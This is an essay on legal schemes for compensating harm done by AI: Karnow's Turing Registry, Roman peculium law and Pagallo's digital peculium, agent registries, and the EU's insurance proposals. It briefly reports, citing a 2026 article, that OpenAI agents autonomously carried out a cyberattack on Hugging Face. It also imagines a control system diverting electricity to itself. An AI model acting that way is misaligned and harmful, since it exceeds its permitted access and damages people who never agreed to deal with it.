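# Registries, insurance funds and the digital peculium: paying for harm done by AI, with or without legal personhood

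## Who pays for harm by an AI system, and Karnow's Turing Registry

When an AI system injures someone or destroys property, courts look for a person or company to pay, whether that is the system's developer, its operator or an insurer of either. But the victim may be unable to prove who was at fault, or the person at fault may have no money. Since the 1990s lawyers and legislators have therefore proposed setting money aside in advance for victims to claim against. In 1996 Curtis Karnow, an American lawyer, suggested a registry that would collect premiums from developers and pay for the damage their programs did. In 2013 Ugo Pagallo, an Italian legal philosopher, drew on the Roman practice of letting slaves manage a stock of assets to propose a digital version for machines. The European Parliament asked for compulsory insurance and a compensation fund in 2017. Delaware has now drafted, but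 not enacted, legislation for a form of company that an AI agent would manage and that would have to hold a minimum amount of capital.

Some of these schemes would make the AI system a legal person, and others try to make that unnecessary. Legal personhood is the capacity to hold property, owe debts, and sue and be sued in one's own name. Both humans and companies have it. Companies usually also have limited liability, which means that the people behind an entity can lose no more than they put into it. If a shareholder invests $10,000 in a company that ends up owing millions, the shareholder loses the $10,000, but the company's creditors can't take the shareholder's house.

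Anyone who sues over an injury must also prove causation, which American courts divide into two inquiries. A cause in fact is something without which the harm would not have happened, and every accident has many. The proximate cause is the one that a court singles out as legally responsible, mostly by asking what a reasonable person should have foreseen. *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences* (Karnow, 1996) illustrates the difference with a factory that tests matches in a room full of inert gas. Oxygen leaks in, and the next match blows up the building. The match is a cause in fact, but most people would blame the leak.

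A fund can add to the liability of creators and owners or replace it. Suppose an AI system does $10 million of damage and its fund holds $1 million. If the fund adds to the developer's liability, the victims collect $1 million and can still sue the developer for the other $9 million. If it replaces that liability, they collect $1 million and bear the rest of the loss themselves. Replacement may still be better for a victim who would have lost in court, or won against a developer who couldn't pay. The most important facts about any such fund are therefore who pays into it and what creators and owners still owe once it exists.

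### Why Karnow expected the courts to fail

Karnow, a former federal prosecutor in private practice in San Francisco, first presented a summary of the argument in August 1995 at DEF CON, a hackers' conference in Las Vegas. He forecast that people would soon hand decisions to "intelligent agents", programs that collect information and act on it without asking. He expected these agents to work in ensembles of many small programs, written by many authors and spread across many machines, that would rewrite themselves and one another as they ran. He assumed that some of their decisions would be "pathological", by which he meant both unforeseen and destructive.

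Karnow's example is an imaginary air traffic control system named Alef. Aircraft makers, radar makers, pilots and control-tower staff all write parts of it, and some parts write other parts. Programs constantly join and leave the system. Alef may route the same flight differently from one day to the next, and forbidding this would defeat its purpose. It might mistake a pilot's sudden descent to avoid a collision for a fuel problem, or lose contact with a plane at a critical moment because two of its parts are competing for memory.

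The victims of the resulting crash would struggle to find someone to sue. Karnow points out that defendants are liable only if they should have foreseen the type of harm that occurred, and expecting software to malfunction somehow is not enough. Since nobody could have foreseen Alef's particular misjudgment, he argues that courts should treat it as a superseding cause, an intervening event so unexpected that it frees everyone who acted earlier from liability, as a freak storm might. A judge who wants to blame somebody may also be unable to single out a cause, because the programs that interacted to produce the crash have since changed or vanished, and Karnow writes that error in such a system is "caused by all and none of the transitory participating elements".

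Courts had already relaxed the rules on causation for victims who could not identify who had harmed them. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two people fired and one bullet hit the plaintiff. California's supreme court held both liable unless one could prove that the bullet was not his. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the same court let a plaintiff recover from makers of an interchangeable drug in proportion to their market shares. Karnow answers that both decisions only shift the burden of proof about cause in fact. A defendant who can show that the bullet or the drug was not his still wins. Even strict liability, which does not require fault, requires a cause in fact.

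Karnow's argument is strong on selection but weaker on foreseeability. Karnow himself says that what counts as foreseeable changes over time. Bars, for example, were once not liable for harm caused by drunk customers they watched drive away, but some later were. The same can happen with AI agents. In an August 2026 article on infrastructure for agents, Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a cyberattack that OpenAI's agents carried out autonomously on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack was traced to OpenAI, though they warn that later attacks may be harder to trace. After such an incident, a developer will struggle to persuade a judge that break-ins by agents are unforeseeable. Karnow's argument still holds for accidents with many contributors, each of whom can blame the others.

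Legislators could also make whoever operates a system like Alef pay for such accidents regardless of fault. Karnow dislikes remedies of that kind because he fears that people will be "unfairly charged for damages they could not have prevented or previewed", and that harsh statutes will deter developers. His alternative spreads the cost over all developers before anything goes wrong.

### How the Registry works

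Karnow thinks it is possible to estimate how often agents of a given kind will do harm, even though no one can predict what a particular agent will do wrong. Life insurers similarly estimate deaths without knowing who will die. The Turing Registry would sell protection based on such estimates. Karnow took its name, which refers to the mathematician Alan Turing, from a William Gibson novel.

Karnow gives the example of a software travel agent that learns its owner's habits and deals with the booking systems of airlines and hotels. Its developer submits it to the Registry, which checks whether it carries a virus, how likely it is to stray outside the travel business, whether it obeys remote instructions, how fast it cancels itself when it lands in another network, and what it may decide alone. The Registry then quotes a premium that rises with the agent's ability to react, improvise and handle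 many contexts, "in short, its intelligence". An agent that could reach power grids or the controllers of nuclear plants would cost far more to register than one that books rooms.

Once the developer pays, the Registry inserts a unique encrypted warranty into the agent. Sites such as those of United Airlines and Hilton admit only agents that carry one. No statute requires this, so Karnow relies on the sites' self-interest. He thinks the scheme would police itself if enough of them refused uncertified programs.

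If the travel agent blocks five floors of a hotel over Christmas as a precaution, the hotel would have to show in court that a particular person should have foreseen this. To be paid by the Registry, it would only have to show that a certified agent was a cause in fact, regardless of fault or proximate cause. The Registry would pay on the same terms if an aircraft under Alef's control flew into a mountain.

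The money comes from developers, or from others with an interest in using, licensing or selling the agent, who would presumably pass some of the cost on in their prices. Karnow mentions no public contribution and gives no figures for premiums or reserves. He also leaves open whether anyone can rate the risk well enough, which he calls a technical question beyond his article, and insurers are still working on it.

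### Why he says it is not ordinary insurance

Karnow grants that the Registry is insurance in the loose sense that it indemnifies people against loss. He objects to ordinary policies because they depend on proximate cause. A liability insurer pays when someone establishes a claim against the policyholder, so the victim must first win, or be likely to win, the lawsuit that Karnow thinks is unwinnable. A policy on one's own property avoids that lawsuit, but such policies, even "all risk" ones, have exclusions, for instance for the policyholder's willful acts. When an excluded cause and a covered cause together produce a loss, the insurer and policyholder go to court over which cause was proximate.

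The Registry probably does not escape the problem of proximate cause entirely. Karnow suggests that it might refuse to pay a site that lacked backups or adequate security, and that its contracts might cover only "immediate" effects, such as corrupted data, and not a fall in the share price of a company that makes radar parts. Somebody must then decide which effects are immediate, which is much the same decision that judges make about proximate cause, except that a contract draws the line in advance. His proposal usefully narrows the dispute and moves it from tort law into contract law.

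A program that copies and rewrites itself is hard to certify, because it may no longer contain the code that the Registry examined, and a copied fragment looks exactly like the original. Karnow compares the task to nailing Jell-O to a wall and proposes certifying the program's traffic instead. The Registry would approve only programs that attach an authenticating tag to every message they send, and receiving systems would process no message without one. His model is the mutating virus, which changes small parts of its genetic sequence, enough to evade the immune system, while the rest persists. A gatekeeper at the airline would only have to check the tag, and would not need to know which program sent the message or how that program had changed.

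The tags also matter for payment, although Karnow presents them mainly as a means of admission. The Registry pays on proof of cause in fact, and even that may be hard to establish when many programs interact. A log of tagged messages would at least show whether certified agents had been active in the system that failed.

### The limits, and what developers still owe

Karnow acknowledges that the Registry would not cover everyone an AI system harms. It protects sites that admit certified agents. If Alef diverts electricity to its own machines and causes a neighborhood brownout, or routes aircraft so low that they become a nuisance, the residents are not covered because they run no such site. He expects this gap to shrink as digital systems spread, because the electricity company will then be a host that has admitted Alef, and the resulting damage will qualify. That helps the company, but it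 is less clear whether it helps the households affected, since he also lists brownouts among the less direct effects that a Registry might decline to cover.

Karnow also expects lawsuits to continue. Sites will sue when the Registry refuses to pay, and developers will allege restraint of trade when it refuses to certify. He regards these as fairly ordinary commercial disputes that don't require the impossible inquiry into causes. He imagines several competing registries, which might limit what they pay per agent, per site or per event, and one bad crash could easily exceed such a limit.

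That limit applies to the fund. It is not a liability cap, which is the most a responsible party must pay however large the harm. Karnow only partly settles whether developers owe anything beyond their premiums. He says the owner of a damaged site could still sue the programmer of an agent designed to cause the damage. He also accepts that courts trace many computer errors to somebody's negligence and rightly hold that person liable, and nothing in the Registry's rules bars those claims. He believes no human would be liable for the unforeseeable failures of large ensembles, so in those cases the Registry would pay for harm that courts would not have compensated.

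Karnow does not settle what happens when the Registry's cover and a developer's own liability overlap. Suppose a careless developer's certified agent does $10 million of damage to a site and the Registry's limit is $1 million. The article does not say whether the site can take the $1 million and sue for the balance, whether the Registry can recover its payment from the developer, or whether a developer can make sites waive their claims before its agent will do business with them. Developers who had paid premiums for years would surely press for a release from liability in return, and Karnow's worry about frightening them off suggests some sympathy. But he describes the premium as buying protection for the sites where an agent works and never says that it buys immunity for the developer, so the Registry, as written, adds to what developers owe.

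### No personhood required

In this scheme, the agent owns nothing and nobody sues it. Every transaction is between people or companies. A developer pays, a registry certifies the agent, and an airline or hotel claims compensation.

Two years before the Registry article, Karnow (1994) proposed in *The Encrypted Self* that the law recognize "epers", electronic personalities that would act online for a human being and shield that person from certain kinds of liability or exposure. Epers would hold money and bank accounts and have access to credit. He modeled them explicitly on the corporation, and courts would disregard the legal fiction where people abused it and pursue the humans behind it. Their purpose was privacy, so that someone could, for example, buy a plane ticket without giving the airline a life history. In a footnote to the Registry article, Karnow wrote that this framework does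 not solve the problems of distributed agency and the breakdown of causation.

This follows from the rest of his argument, because making Alef a legal person does not help a court determine which of its shifting parts caused the crash, or where Alef ends and the neighboring systems begin. It also does not provide any money.

Pagallo later grouped Karnow with writers who would register machines as the law registers corporations. That description fits his epers of 1994 better than his Registry of 1996. Registering a corporation creates a person with a name and assets that persists while its staff and shareholders change, whereas the Turing certificate creates no person and works more like a safety inspection with a compensation scheme attached. Karnow himself contrasts programs with corporations. He says the law treats both as things that persist through time, but this fiction becomes less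 useful the more a program's real behavior departs from it.

Four years earlier, the law professor Lawrence Solum (1992) asked in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* whether an AI could serve as a trustee, someone who holds and manages property for the benefit of others. He used the question mainly to test philosophical claims about whether machines can think. But a trustee who breaches the trust owes the beneficiaries compensation, so an AI trustee acting in its own name would need assets or insurance for them to collect any money from it. Insurance would then support the AI's standing as a person by letting it meet its own debts, whereas Karnow's fund compensates the victim without anyone having to decide whether the AI is a legal person.

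### Registration returns

Registration has since become a common proposal, often with a narrower aim. The European Parliament's 2017 plan included a register of advanced robots, and Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues for registration and identification regimes for autonomous agents. Hadfield and colleagues outline a system that would give each agent an identifier that works like a license plate. The identifier reveals little by itself, but a third-party registry can link it to the person or company responsible. They think industry could start without new legislation. They also doubt that accountability requires personhood, because personhood might let people evade liability by offloading it onto an agent. A registry of this kind can identify a defendant but holds no money for compensation, so it does little for a victim whose defendant is judgment-proof,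 meaning too poor to pay what a court awards.

Other designs combine a registry with a fund and a new legal status. *Decentralized Governance of AI Agents* (2024) proposed a global registry together with special legal entities for AI, limited liability and mandatory insurance. Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, arranges similar elements in three tiers. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration makes it what he calls a legal-governance object, with defined attributes and legal protections meant to encourage voluntary registration. Full registration requires a surety bond, which is a third party's guarantee to pay up to a set sum if the principal defaults, and a dispute-resolution contract that both people and software can read. A program on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls, would administer the bond. Werbach expects the resulting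 records to let insurers enter the market, and the arrangement to sustain itself without government mandates.

Like Karnow, Werbach relies on voluntary enrollment. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, explain why that may not be enough. They also want a public register, but of companies that AIs run and humans own. Each act of such a company would carry a digital certificate, much like Karnow's tagged message. They agree that a bank or supplier can insist on dealing only with registered agents, but a pedestrian hit by an AI-operated vehicle has no such choice. Werbach's market incentives don't directly protect the pedestrian, or the household left in the dark in Karnow's example. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib would therefore eventually make registration compulsory for agents that act in public. They reject blockchain for the register because its designers built it to work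 anonymously and without the state, while the register is meant to tie agents to known people and let the state govern them.

Like Karnow, Werbach has the private parties behind an agent put up the money, but as a bond instead of a pooled premium. He takes the opposite approach to what those parties still owe. Karnow attracts developers by giving their agents access to airlines and hotels, while Werbach offers limited liability. The backstop is veil-piercing, in which a court may disregard the separate entity and hold the people behind it liable, typically where they have abused it. The registrant therefore gives up anonymity, and at the top tier some money, in exchange for a limit on what it can lose.

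Only full registration requires a bond, but legal protections begin one tier lower. If those protections include limited liability, the people behind a standard-tier agent could be shielded with no bond in place. Anyone the agent injured would then have to hope for insurance or persuade a court to pierce the veil. Requiring the bond before any limit on liability takes effect would close that gap, but it would also make registration less attractive, and the scheme depends on people registering voluntarily.

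## The peculium in Roman law and Pagallo's digital peculium

Roman masters had a bargain much like the one Werbach offers. A master could let a slave, whom the law treated as property, manage a fund of money and goods called the peculium, and in many cases the master could lose no more than that fund. The idea appeals to lawyers who write about software and robots because it attaches money to an agent that is not a legal person. But the peculium was part of a larger set of rules, some of which made the master liable in full.

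### What a Roman master owed

Under the oldest Roman rules, whatever a slave acquired belonged to the master, but the slave's debts did not bind the master. The praetor, the magistrate who decided which lawsuits could go ahead, later began to let creditors sue masters. Cassarino (2016), in *El papel de la actio tributoria en el sistema de los procedimientos*, dates this change to about the end of the First Punic War in 241 BC. There were eventually six such actions. In each, the claim named the slave who had made the contract, while the judgment named the master, who had to pay. Creditors could bring the same actions against fathers for the debts of sons and daughters under their legal power.

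Suppose a slave has a peculium worth 100, owes his master 40 and owes a wine merchant 90. The merchant can bring the action on the peculium (*actio de peculio*) even if the master never agreed to the purchase. *The Four Commentaries of Gaius*, a second-century AD textbook, explains that the master pays up to the value of the peculium but first deducts what the slave owes him. The merchant therefore gets 60.

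The jurist Ulpian explains the deduction in the Digest, the emperor Justinian's sixth-century collection of legal writings (translated by Scott, 1932, *The Digest or Pandects*). He presumed that the master had acted before everyone else and had already collected what he was owed. The first of the other creditors to obtain a judgment was paid first, and a slower one might find nothing left. The merchant could sue again for the missing 30 if the peculium later grew.

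The master still owned the peculium and could take it back at any time, so creditors could suddenly lose their security. The praetor therefore counted anything the master had removed with malicious intent as still part of the peculium. Assets the master had withdrawn honestly were not counted, which left creditors with less.

A second action (*actio de in rem verso*) let the creditor recover whatever the slave had spent for the master's benefit. Gaius imagines a slave who borrows ten sesterces and uses five to pay one of the master's creditors. The master owes those five in full, and the other five only up to what the peculium can cover. If the slave in the earlier example had also spent 20 on repairing the master's house, with 100 still in the peculium, then by Gaius's rule the merchant would get 20 for the repairs and 60 from the peculium, or 80 in all.

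Ulpian's version, in Scott's translation, is less generous to creditors. A benefit to the master counted only to the extent that it exceeded what the slave owed him, so if a slave owed 30 and spent 40 on the master's affairs, the creditor could claim only 10. In the example the slave owes 40, so the merchant would have no separate claim for repairs worth 20. The merchant would probably still collect 80, because the repairs would reduce both the slave's debt and the master's deduction from 40 to 20. If the slave still owed 40 after that credit, the merchant would collect only 60.

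The master lost the right to deduct if he knew that the slave was trading with the peculium and did not object. He then had to share the trading stock with the other creditors in proportion to what each was owed. If the whole 100 is trading stock, the claims on it come to 130, and the merchant gets 90/130 of it, or about 69. The jurist Julian, also in Scott's translation, gives the case of a master who had lent 15 gold pieces and two other creditors who had lent 30 between them, with trading stock worth 30. The master's share was 10, so if he kept 15, the creditors could recover the extra 5 through the action over trading stock (*actio tributoria*).

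Gaius thought creditors generally did better with the action on the peculium, because the action over trading stock reached only the assets used in that trade. If only half of the slave's 100 were stock, the merchant would get about 35 by sharing the stock and 60 by suing on the peculium.

None of these limits applied if the master had authorized the deal, or had put the slave in charge of a shop, a ship or some other business and the debt arose from it. The merchant would then recover the full 90, whatever was in the peculium. Gaius reasons that someone who deals with a slave on the master's orders is relying on the master's credit. He adds that nobody who could claim the whole debt this way would be foolish enough to bother proving what the peculium held. In Scott's Digest, Ulpian justifies full liability for ships by saying that people often have to deal with a ship's captain without being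 able to check who he is.

A master could avoid full liability for a shop manager by posting a notice forbidding contracts with the manager. Ulpian required the notice to be in plain letters, legible from the ground, in front of the shop, and in Greek or Latin depending on the neighborhood. A customer who could not read had no excuse, but if rain washed the notice away or a passerby took it down, the master was liable again. The master could also set conditions, such as requiring a pledge, but could not mislead customers by repeatedly changing them. Even a valid notice did not protect the peculium. Under a ruling in Scott's Digest, a creditor who dealt with the slave despite the master's prohibition could still sue for up to the peculium's value.

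### Pagallo's two versions

Andrew Katz suggested in *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome* (2008) that the peculium might suit transactions made by software. Pagallo applied this idea to robots in *Killers, fridges, and slaves* (2011) and developed it at greater length as the "digital peculium" in *The Laws of Robots* (2013).

Pagallo argues against the rule that a robot is a mere tool and that its user is bound by whatever it agrees to. An American model statute of 1999 applied this rule to electronic agents, even where no human knew of or reviewed what the agent did. A user who wants compensation from the manufacturer must then prove that the robot was defective when it left the manufacturer's control, and that the defect was the proximate cause of the loss. Pagallo thinks this puts some losses on the wrong person. If a website offers an item at an obviously mistaken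 price, for instance, the buyer is often best placed to notice. He also fears that strict liability will discourage people from using robots, and that a robot's bad decisions could ruin its owner. But people who trade with the robot need to know that someone will pay them. Limiting the owner's liability to a fund that they can count on is meant to protect both the owner and the people who trade with the robot.

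Pagallo's example is "i-Jeeves", a robotic assistant that plans a professor's lecture tour of Oxford, Barcelona, Heidelberg, Athens and Paris. It weighs budget, travel time and weather, and it may book the flights and hotels itself. Suppose it has a portfolio of €2,000 and mistakenly reserves a whole hotel, costing the hotel €10,000.

In Pagallo's first version, the professor is liable only up to the value of the portfolio, possibly with compulsory insurance on top. The hotel collects €2,000 plus whatever the insurance pays, and it keeps any legal claim it has against the manufacturer. In the second version, the law would release designers, manufacturers, operators and users from liability, and only the robot would pay. Pagallo considers it an advantage that the hotel would no longer have to find out who had authorized i-Jeeves to do what. But without insurance, the hotel could not recover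 the remaining €8,000 from anyone.

The money in the fund apparently comes from the owner. Pagallo writes of a sum "granted" to the machine, as the Roman master granted the peculium, and he mentions no contribution from manufacturers. In the first version, the person who benefits from the limit therefore also pays for it. In the second, manufacturers are released from liability without having to contribute, although they are usually better able than a professor to prevent a malfunction.

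The Roman precedent supports even the first version less than it seems to. Pagallo emphasizes the *institor*, the slave who ran a bakery or a barbershop, and says that most of the time a master's liability was limited to the peculium. But a master was fully liable for an *institor*'s business unless he had posted a notice. A Roman lawyer would probably have held the professor fully liable for i-Jeeves's hotel bookings too, because the professor told it to make them. The peculium limited liability mainly for business a slave did without such an appointment or order, and people mostly use AI agents for tasks they have assigned.

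Klaus Heine and Alberto Quintavalla argue in *Bridging the Accountability Gap of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that Roman law gradually came to allocate risk through several coexisting remedies, which served the competing interests of slave owners and the people who dealt with their slaves. On that reading, a legislator who wanted to follow Rome would limit the owner's liability for some of an AI agent's dealings and keep full liability for others. Copying the peculium alone would give owners the protection that Roman masters had, but would leave out most of the remedies that Roman creditors had.

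The second version, in which the robot is the only debtor, has no Roman precedent. Ulpian wrote that a slave, strictly speaking, cannot owe anything, and the defendant was always the master. The robot would have to be able to hold the fund and be sued for it, which amounts to legal personhood at least for that purpose. Pagallo compares this arrangement to the way the law treats "traditional artificial persons", such as companies. In *Vital, Sophia, and Co.* (2018) he rejected full legal personhood for AI robots for the foreseeable future, though he wanted lawmakers to consider new forms of accountability for them in contracts and business. The first version fits that position more easily, since the fund can remain the owner's property.

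Either version would need rules for the practical problems that the Roman jurists discussed at length. Software could improve on a painted sign, because a hotel's booking system could check the portfolio's balance before accepting a reservation. But if ten hotels each see the same €2,000, and the first to win a judgment takes it, the balance guarantees nothing to the other nine. The scheme would have to reserve part of the portfolio for each contract or divide it among the creditors in proportion to their claims, as with the slave's trading stock. It would also need a rule to stop owners from emptying the portfolio when a claim is on its way, and another on whether they may pay themselves first.

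### The comparison with slavery

Many readers will object morally to comparing machines with slaves. The comparison can make the ownership of human beings look like a clever piece of commercial law. And if machines ever come to have interests, people used to thinking of them as slaves may find it easier to ignore those interests.

Pagallo replies that the parallel does not mean we should treat robots as slaves. He suggests that they might deserve respect and protection as "informational objects", and that the law could punish owners who destroy them without justification. This suggestion depends on a contested ethical theory in which damaging information is itself an evil. A simpler reply is that, in the Roman sources, free sons and daughters had peculia too, under largely the same rules, and a man could be consul while still under his father's power. The peculium therefore does not depend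 on slavery, and a legislator could adopt it without comparing robots to slaves.

Slaves and AI systems also differ in their incentive to protect a peculium. According to the jurists in Scott's Digest, a peculium could include what a slave had saved by his own thrift. Slaves sometimes paid for their freedom, and a master could free a slave by will and leave him the peculium as well. A slave with such prospects had good reason to look after the fund. An AI system has no comparable stake in its portfolio, so the incentive to avoid losses has to come from the people behind it, and the scheme limits their liability.

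### Pedestrians and other involuntary creditors

The wine merchant and the hotel could look into the agent's finances, ask for a deposit or go elsewhere, but the pedestrian in Arbel, Goldstein and Salib's argument had none of these options. The pedestrian is an involuntary creditor, someone who is owed money for an injury but never chose to deal with the debtor.

The Romans had separate rules for such cases. If a slave stole something or injured someone, Gaius writes, the master could either pay the damages or surrender the slave to the victim. He thought it unjust for a slave's misconduct to cost the master more than the slave was worth. The victim sued whoever owned the slave at the time of the lawsuit. Surrender also limited the master's liability, but the limit depended on the slave's value rather than the size of the peculium. This rule would work badly for driverless cars, since the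 owner could hand over a wreck. Gaius even mentions that if the slave had died, the master was released from liability by surrendering the body.

In 2011 Pagallo proposed using the peculium mainly for a robot's contracts, and a new kind of liability without fault for the harm it did to others. He thought the right model would depend on the robot. Parents can sometimes escape liability by proving that they could not have prevented what their child did, and owners of animals by proving that the harm was a fortuitous event. Employers are often liable for what their employees do at work, even if they were careful themselves. For robots that resemble employees, he considered limiting the owner's liability to the robot's portfolio and any compulsory insurance.

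Two years later, Pagallo went further and recommended the version in which only the robot pays for "certain applications", including cars driven by what he calls AI chauffeurs. The car's own accountability would guarantee payment for the damage it caused, and users and operators would not be liable for unpredictable malfunctions. He supported the guarantee by pointing to the robot's "contractual counterparties", a term that covers a passenger who hires the car but not a pedestrian it hits.

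Pagallo recognizes this difficulty. He concludes that claims in tort, the law of injuries outside contract, go "beyond the contractual mechanism of *peculium*". His example is a robot nanny that is looking after someone's elderly mother and hurts one of her visitors. He turns to other rules for this kind of harm, including those on dangerous animals, negligent supervision and employers' liability. Yet he thinks the digital peculium may govern some injuries, such as those from road accidents.

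Road accidents seem a poor use for a digital peculium, because anyone near a road can become a creditor of the car. Much then depends on the size of the fund. Pagallo gives no figure and expects projects such as Google's driverless cars to supply the data needed to set one. By 2010 those cars had driven only 1,600 kilometers entirely by themselves. Robotaxi fleets have driven far more since, which makes it easier to estimate how often such cars crash and what the average crash costs.

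A separate fund for each car can be inadequate even if the average loss is estimated accurately. Suppose one car in a thousand injures someone each year and each injury costs $1 million. The expected loss is $1,000 per car. If every car carries a portfolio of $1,000, the victim collects $1,000 and bears the remaining $999,000, while the other 999 portfolios go unused. If the owners instead pay $1,000 each into a common pool, the victim collects the full $1 million. Each car could carry $1 million, but that would tie up a thousand times as much money to pay the same claim. The compulsory insurance that Pagallo mentions as a possible supplement would therefore matter far more than the peculium itself to people who never chose to deal with the machine.

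## Compulsory insurance and compensation funds: the European Parliament's proposal and its fate

European car owners already pool their risks in roughly this way. EU law requires almost every vehicle to be insured against harm to others, including pedestrians and cyclists. EUR-Lex's official summary, *Civil liability insurance for motor vehicles*, gives the current minimum cover as €6.45 million per accident or €1.3 million per injured person for injuries, and €1.3 million per accident for property damage. An insurer can't refuse to compensate a victim because the driver had no license or the car failed to meet technical standards.

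Each member state must have a body, usually known as a guarantee fund, that pays the victims of uninsured drivers and of drivers who flee the scene, at least up to the compulsory minimum. Under the 2009 directive, the fund can't make the victim of an uninsured driver first prove that the driver is unable or unwilling to pay. National law may then let the fund recover the money from the driver. Levies on motor insurers usually finance these funds, so insured motorists end up paying for uninsured ones.

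Neither the insurance nor the fund limits what the driver owes. The directive leaves liability to national law, and its preamble mentions the possibility of victims pursuing the owner or driver for damage above the insured sum. If an accident causes €9 million of injuries and the policy pays €6.45 million, the victims can claim the remaining €2.55 million from the driver, unless national law caps the driver's liability.

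### What Parliament asked for

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament voted by more than three to one to adapt this model to robots. It can't introduce EU legislation, so it asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose a directive. The Commission could refuse but would have to give reasons (EU Reporter, 2017). The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) defined a smart robot as having at least some physical form, so Karnow's software travel agent would probably have fallen outside the scheme.

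Motor insurance mainly covers the mistakes of drivers. When a care robot drops a patient, the cause may be a faulty sensor, a bad software update or an owner who skipped maintenance. Parliament therefore wanted insurance that takes account of everyone in the chain of responsibility (paragraph 57). If one policy covered them all, the insurer could pay the patient first and then work out who was at fault. Parliament suggested that producers or owners might have to buy the policy. A fund would pay where no insurance existed (paragraph 58).

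Parliament asked the Commission to consider whether to create one general fund for all smart robots or a separate fund for each category. A general fund could more easily pay for a large accident, but makers of robot lawnmowers would subsidize makers of surgical robots unless contributions rose with risk, as Karnow's premiums did. Separate funds would avoid this subsidy, but one bad accident could empty the fund of a small category.

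The contribution could be a single fee when the robot goes on sale or a series of payments over its life. A single fee has already been collected if the maker later goes bankrupt, but somebody has to estimate the robot's lifetime risk in advance, and its behavior may change with every update. Periodic payments can be adjusted as the risk changes, provided that someone keeps paying for old robots.

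Each robot would also have a number in an EU register. Anyone dealing with the robot could look up its fund, the contributors and the limits of the fund's liability for property damage. A hotel could check these details before accepting a robot's booking, while a pedestrian could use them only after an accident, to find out where to claim.

### Limited liability in exchange for a contribution

Paragraph 59 of the resolution lists options for the Commission to study. Option (c), which departs from the motor model, would limit the liability of the manufacturer, programmer, owner or user if they contributed to a fund or jointly took out insurance. Yet under paragraph 52, a future law could not restrict damages for harm other than property damage "on the sole grounds that damage is caused by a non-human agent".

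These two paragraphs are compatible if limited liability applies only to property damage. The European Parliament's *Draft report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016) had explicitly restricted property claims to the limits of the fund, but not other claims. Suppose a delivery robot destroys €50,000 of a shopkeeper's stock and causes the shopkeeper €200,000 of injury. If the robot's fund has a property limit of €20,000, the shopkeeper would collect €20,000 for the stock and could claim the full €200,000 for the injury.

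The adopted text no longer contains that explanation, which allows a less generous reading. A manufacturer could argue that its liability is limited because it paid into a fund, and not solely because a robot did the damage, so paragraph 52 doesn't apply. Parliament also set no minimum contribution, so on this reading a small payment might greatly reduce what the manufacturer owed to injured people.

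Other changes to the draft went against the manufacturers. The draft, as quoted by the Oxford Martin School, would have reduced other parties' responsibility as a robot's autonomy grew. Under the adopted paragraph 56, the more autonomous a robot is and the longer its training, the greater the responsibility of whoever trained it. Parliament added that "at least at the present stage" responsibility must lie with a human.

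The best-known option is 59(f), under which the most sophisticated robots might in the long run become electronic persons, responsible for making good the damage they cause. Parliament did not explain where such a robot would get the money. The draft had suggested that a robot's fund might also receive investments, donations and payments for the robot's services, which would have made it resemble a peculium that grew with a slave's earnings. The final version omits this passage too. Option (b) still provides that the fund should "not only" compensate uninsured victims, but it no longer mentions any other purpose.

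Parliament's recommendations were more modest than its list of options. In the annex, it told the Commission that a future law should include registration, compulsory insurance and a supplementary fund, but it did not recommend limited liability or electronic personhood. The ROSE project (2016), which studied robots in welfare services in Finland, had already pointed out that insurance, funds and registration numbers don't require electronic persons.

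### The objections

Insurers objected on the day of the vote. In a statement reproduced in EUbusiness' *Concerns raised over European Parliament robotics report* (2017), Nicolas Jeanmart of Insurance Europe, the industry's federation, argued that compulsory insurance works only where insurers have enough claims data, standardized products and plenty of capacity. He said robotics had none of these, so insurers would have to charge for the uncertainty, and high premiums might keep new products off the market. He also warned that a fund financed by taxpayers or jointly by producers could make each producer less careful.

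Jeanmart attacked a "blanket" scheme, but Parliament had suggested insurance "where relevant and necessary for specific categories of robots", which answers much of the objection, although the annex omitted the qualification. A legislator could begin with machines that have a long enough record, such as driverless cars. The warning about carelessness is harder to dismiss, because if every producer pays the same levy, a careless one saves the full cost of precautions and bears only a fraction of the resulting claims. The problem would be smaller if contributions rose with a producer's accident record, or if the fund could recover its payments from a producer at fault.

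Electronic personhood drew a much larger protest. Delcker (2018), in *Europe divided over robot ‘personhood’*, reported that 156 experts from 14 countries had signed an open letter against it. By June 2018 the letter had 257 signatories, according to RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018).

The signatories of the letter, which Gizmodo quoted at length, rejected the premise that nobody could prove liability for a self-learning robot. They thought this premise overestimated what robots could do and was partly influenced by science fiction. They also argued that no existing model of personhood would fit. If the law treated robots like human beings, robots would acquire human rights, such as dignity and citizenship. Treating them like companies would not work either, because a company has people who represent and direct it.

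The argument about human rights is weak, since companies are legal persons without being citizens. According to Agence Europe's *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human*, Mady Delvaux, the Luxembourg politician who drafted the report, replied that Parliament had never intended to give robots human rights and had only asked the Commission to study the question. The comparison with companies is a better objection, but a law could require a person or company to stand behind each robot. Delvaux told Delcker that a robot would remain a machine with a human behind it.

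The most serious objection concerned money. Nathalie Nevejans, the French law professor who led the protest, told Delcker that legal personhood would "erase the responsibility of manufacturers". It could do so if the robot became the only debtor, as in Pagallo's second version of the digital peculium, but a law could also make the robot liable alongside its manufacturer. The signatories concentrated on personhood, the option that sounded strangest. The less conspicuous option (c) carried much of the same risk for victims, because it could have limited manufacturers' liability without making any robot a person.

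### What became law

In March 2018, shortly before the open letter appeared, the European Commission (2018) invited applications for an expert group on liability and new technologies. The group published its findings and non-binding recommendations in November 2019. It concluded that autonomous systems did not need legal personality, because existing persons or bodies could and should answer for the harm they caused. It considered compulsory insurance suitable for some technologies, especially where harm could be frequent or severe and the operator might be unable to pay. It also saw a use for funds that pay victims who have a valid claim but cannot collect on it.

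The European Parliament then changed its approach in *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), which declared legal personality for AI systems unnecessary. It asked for a regulation that would make operators of high-risk AI strictly liable and require them to carry insurance. An operator could be the company that deploys a system and benefits from it, or the one that continuously supplies its data and technical support. If there were several operators, a victim could claim the whole sum from any of them. The rules would apply to virtual as well as physical activities, so software would no longer be excluded.

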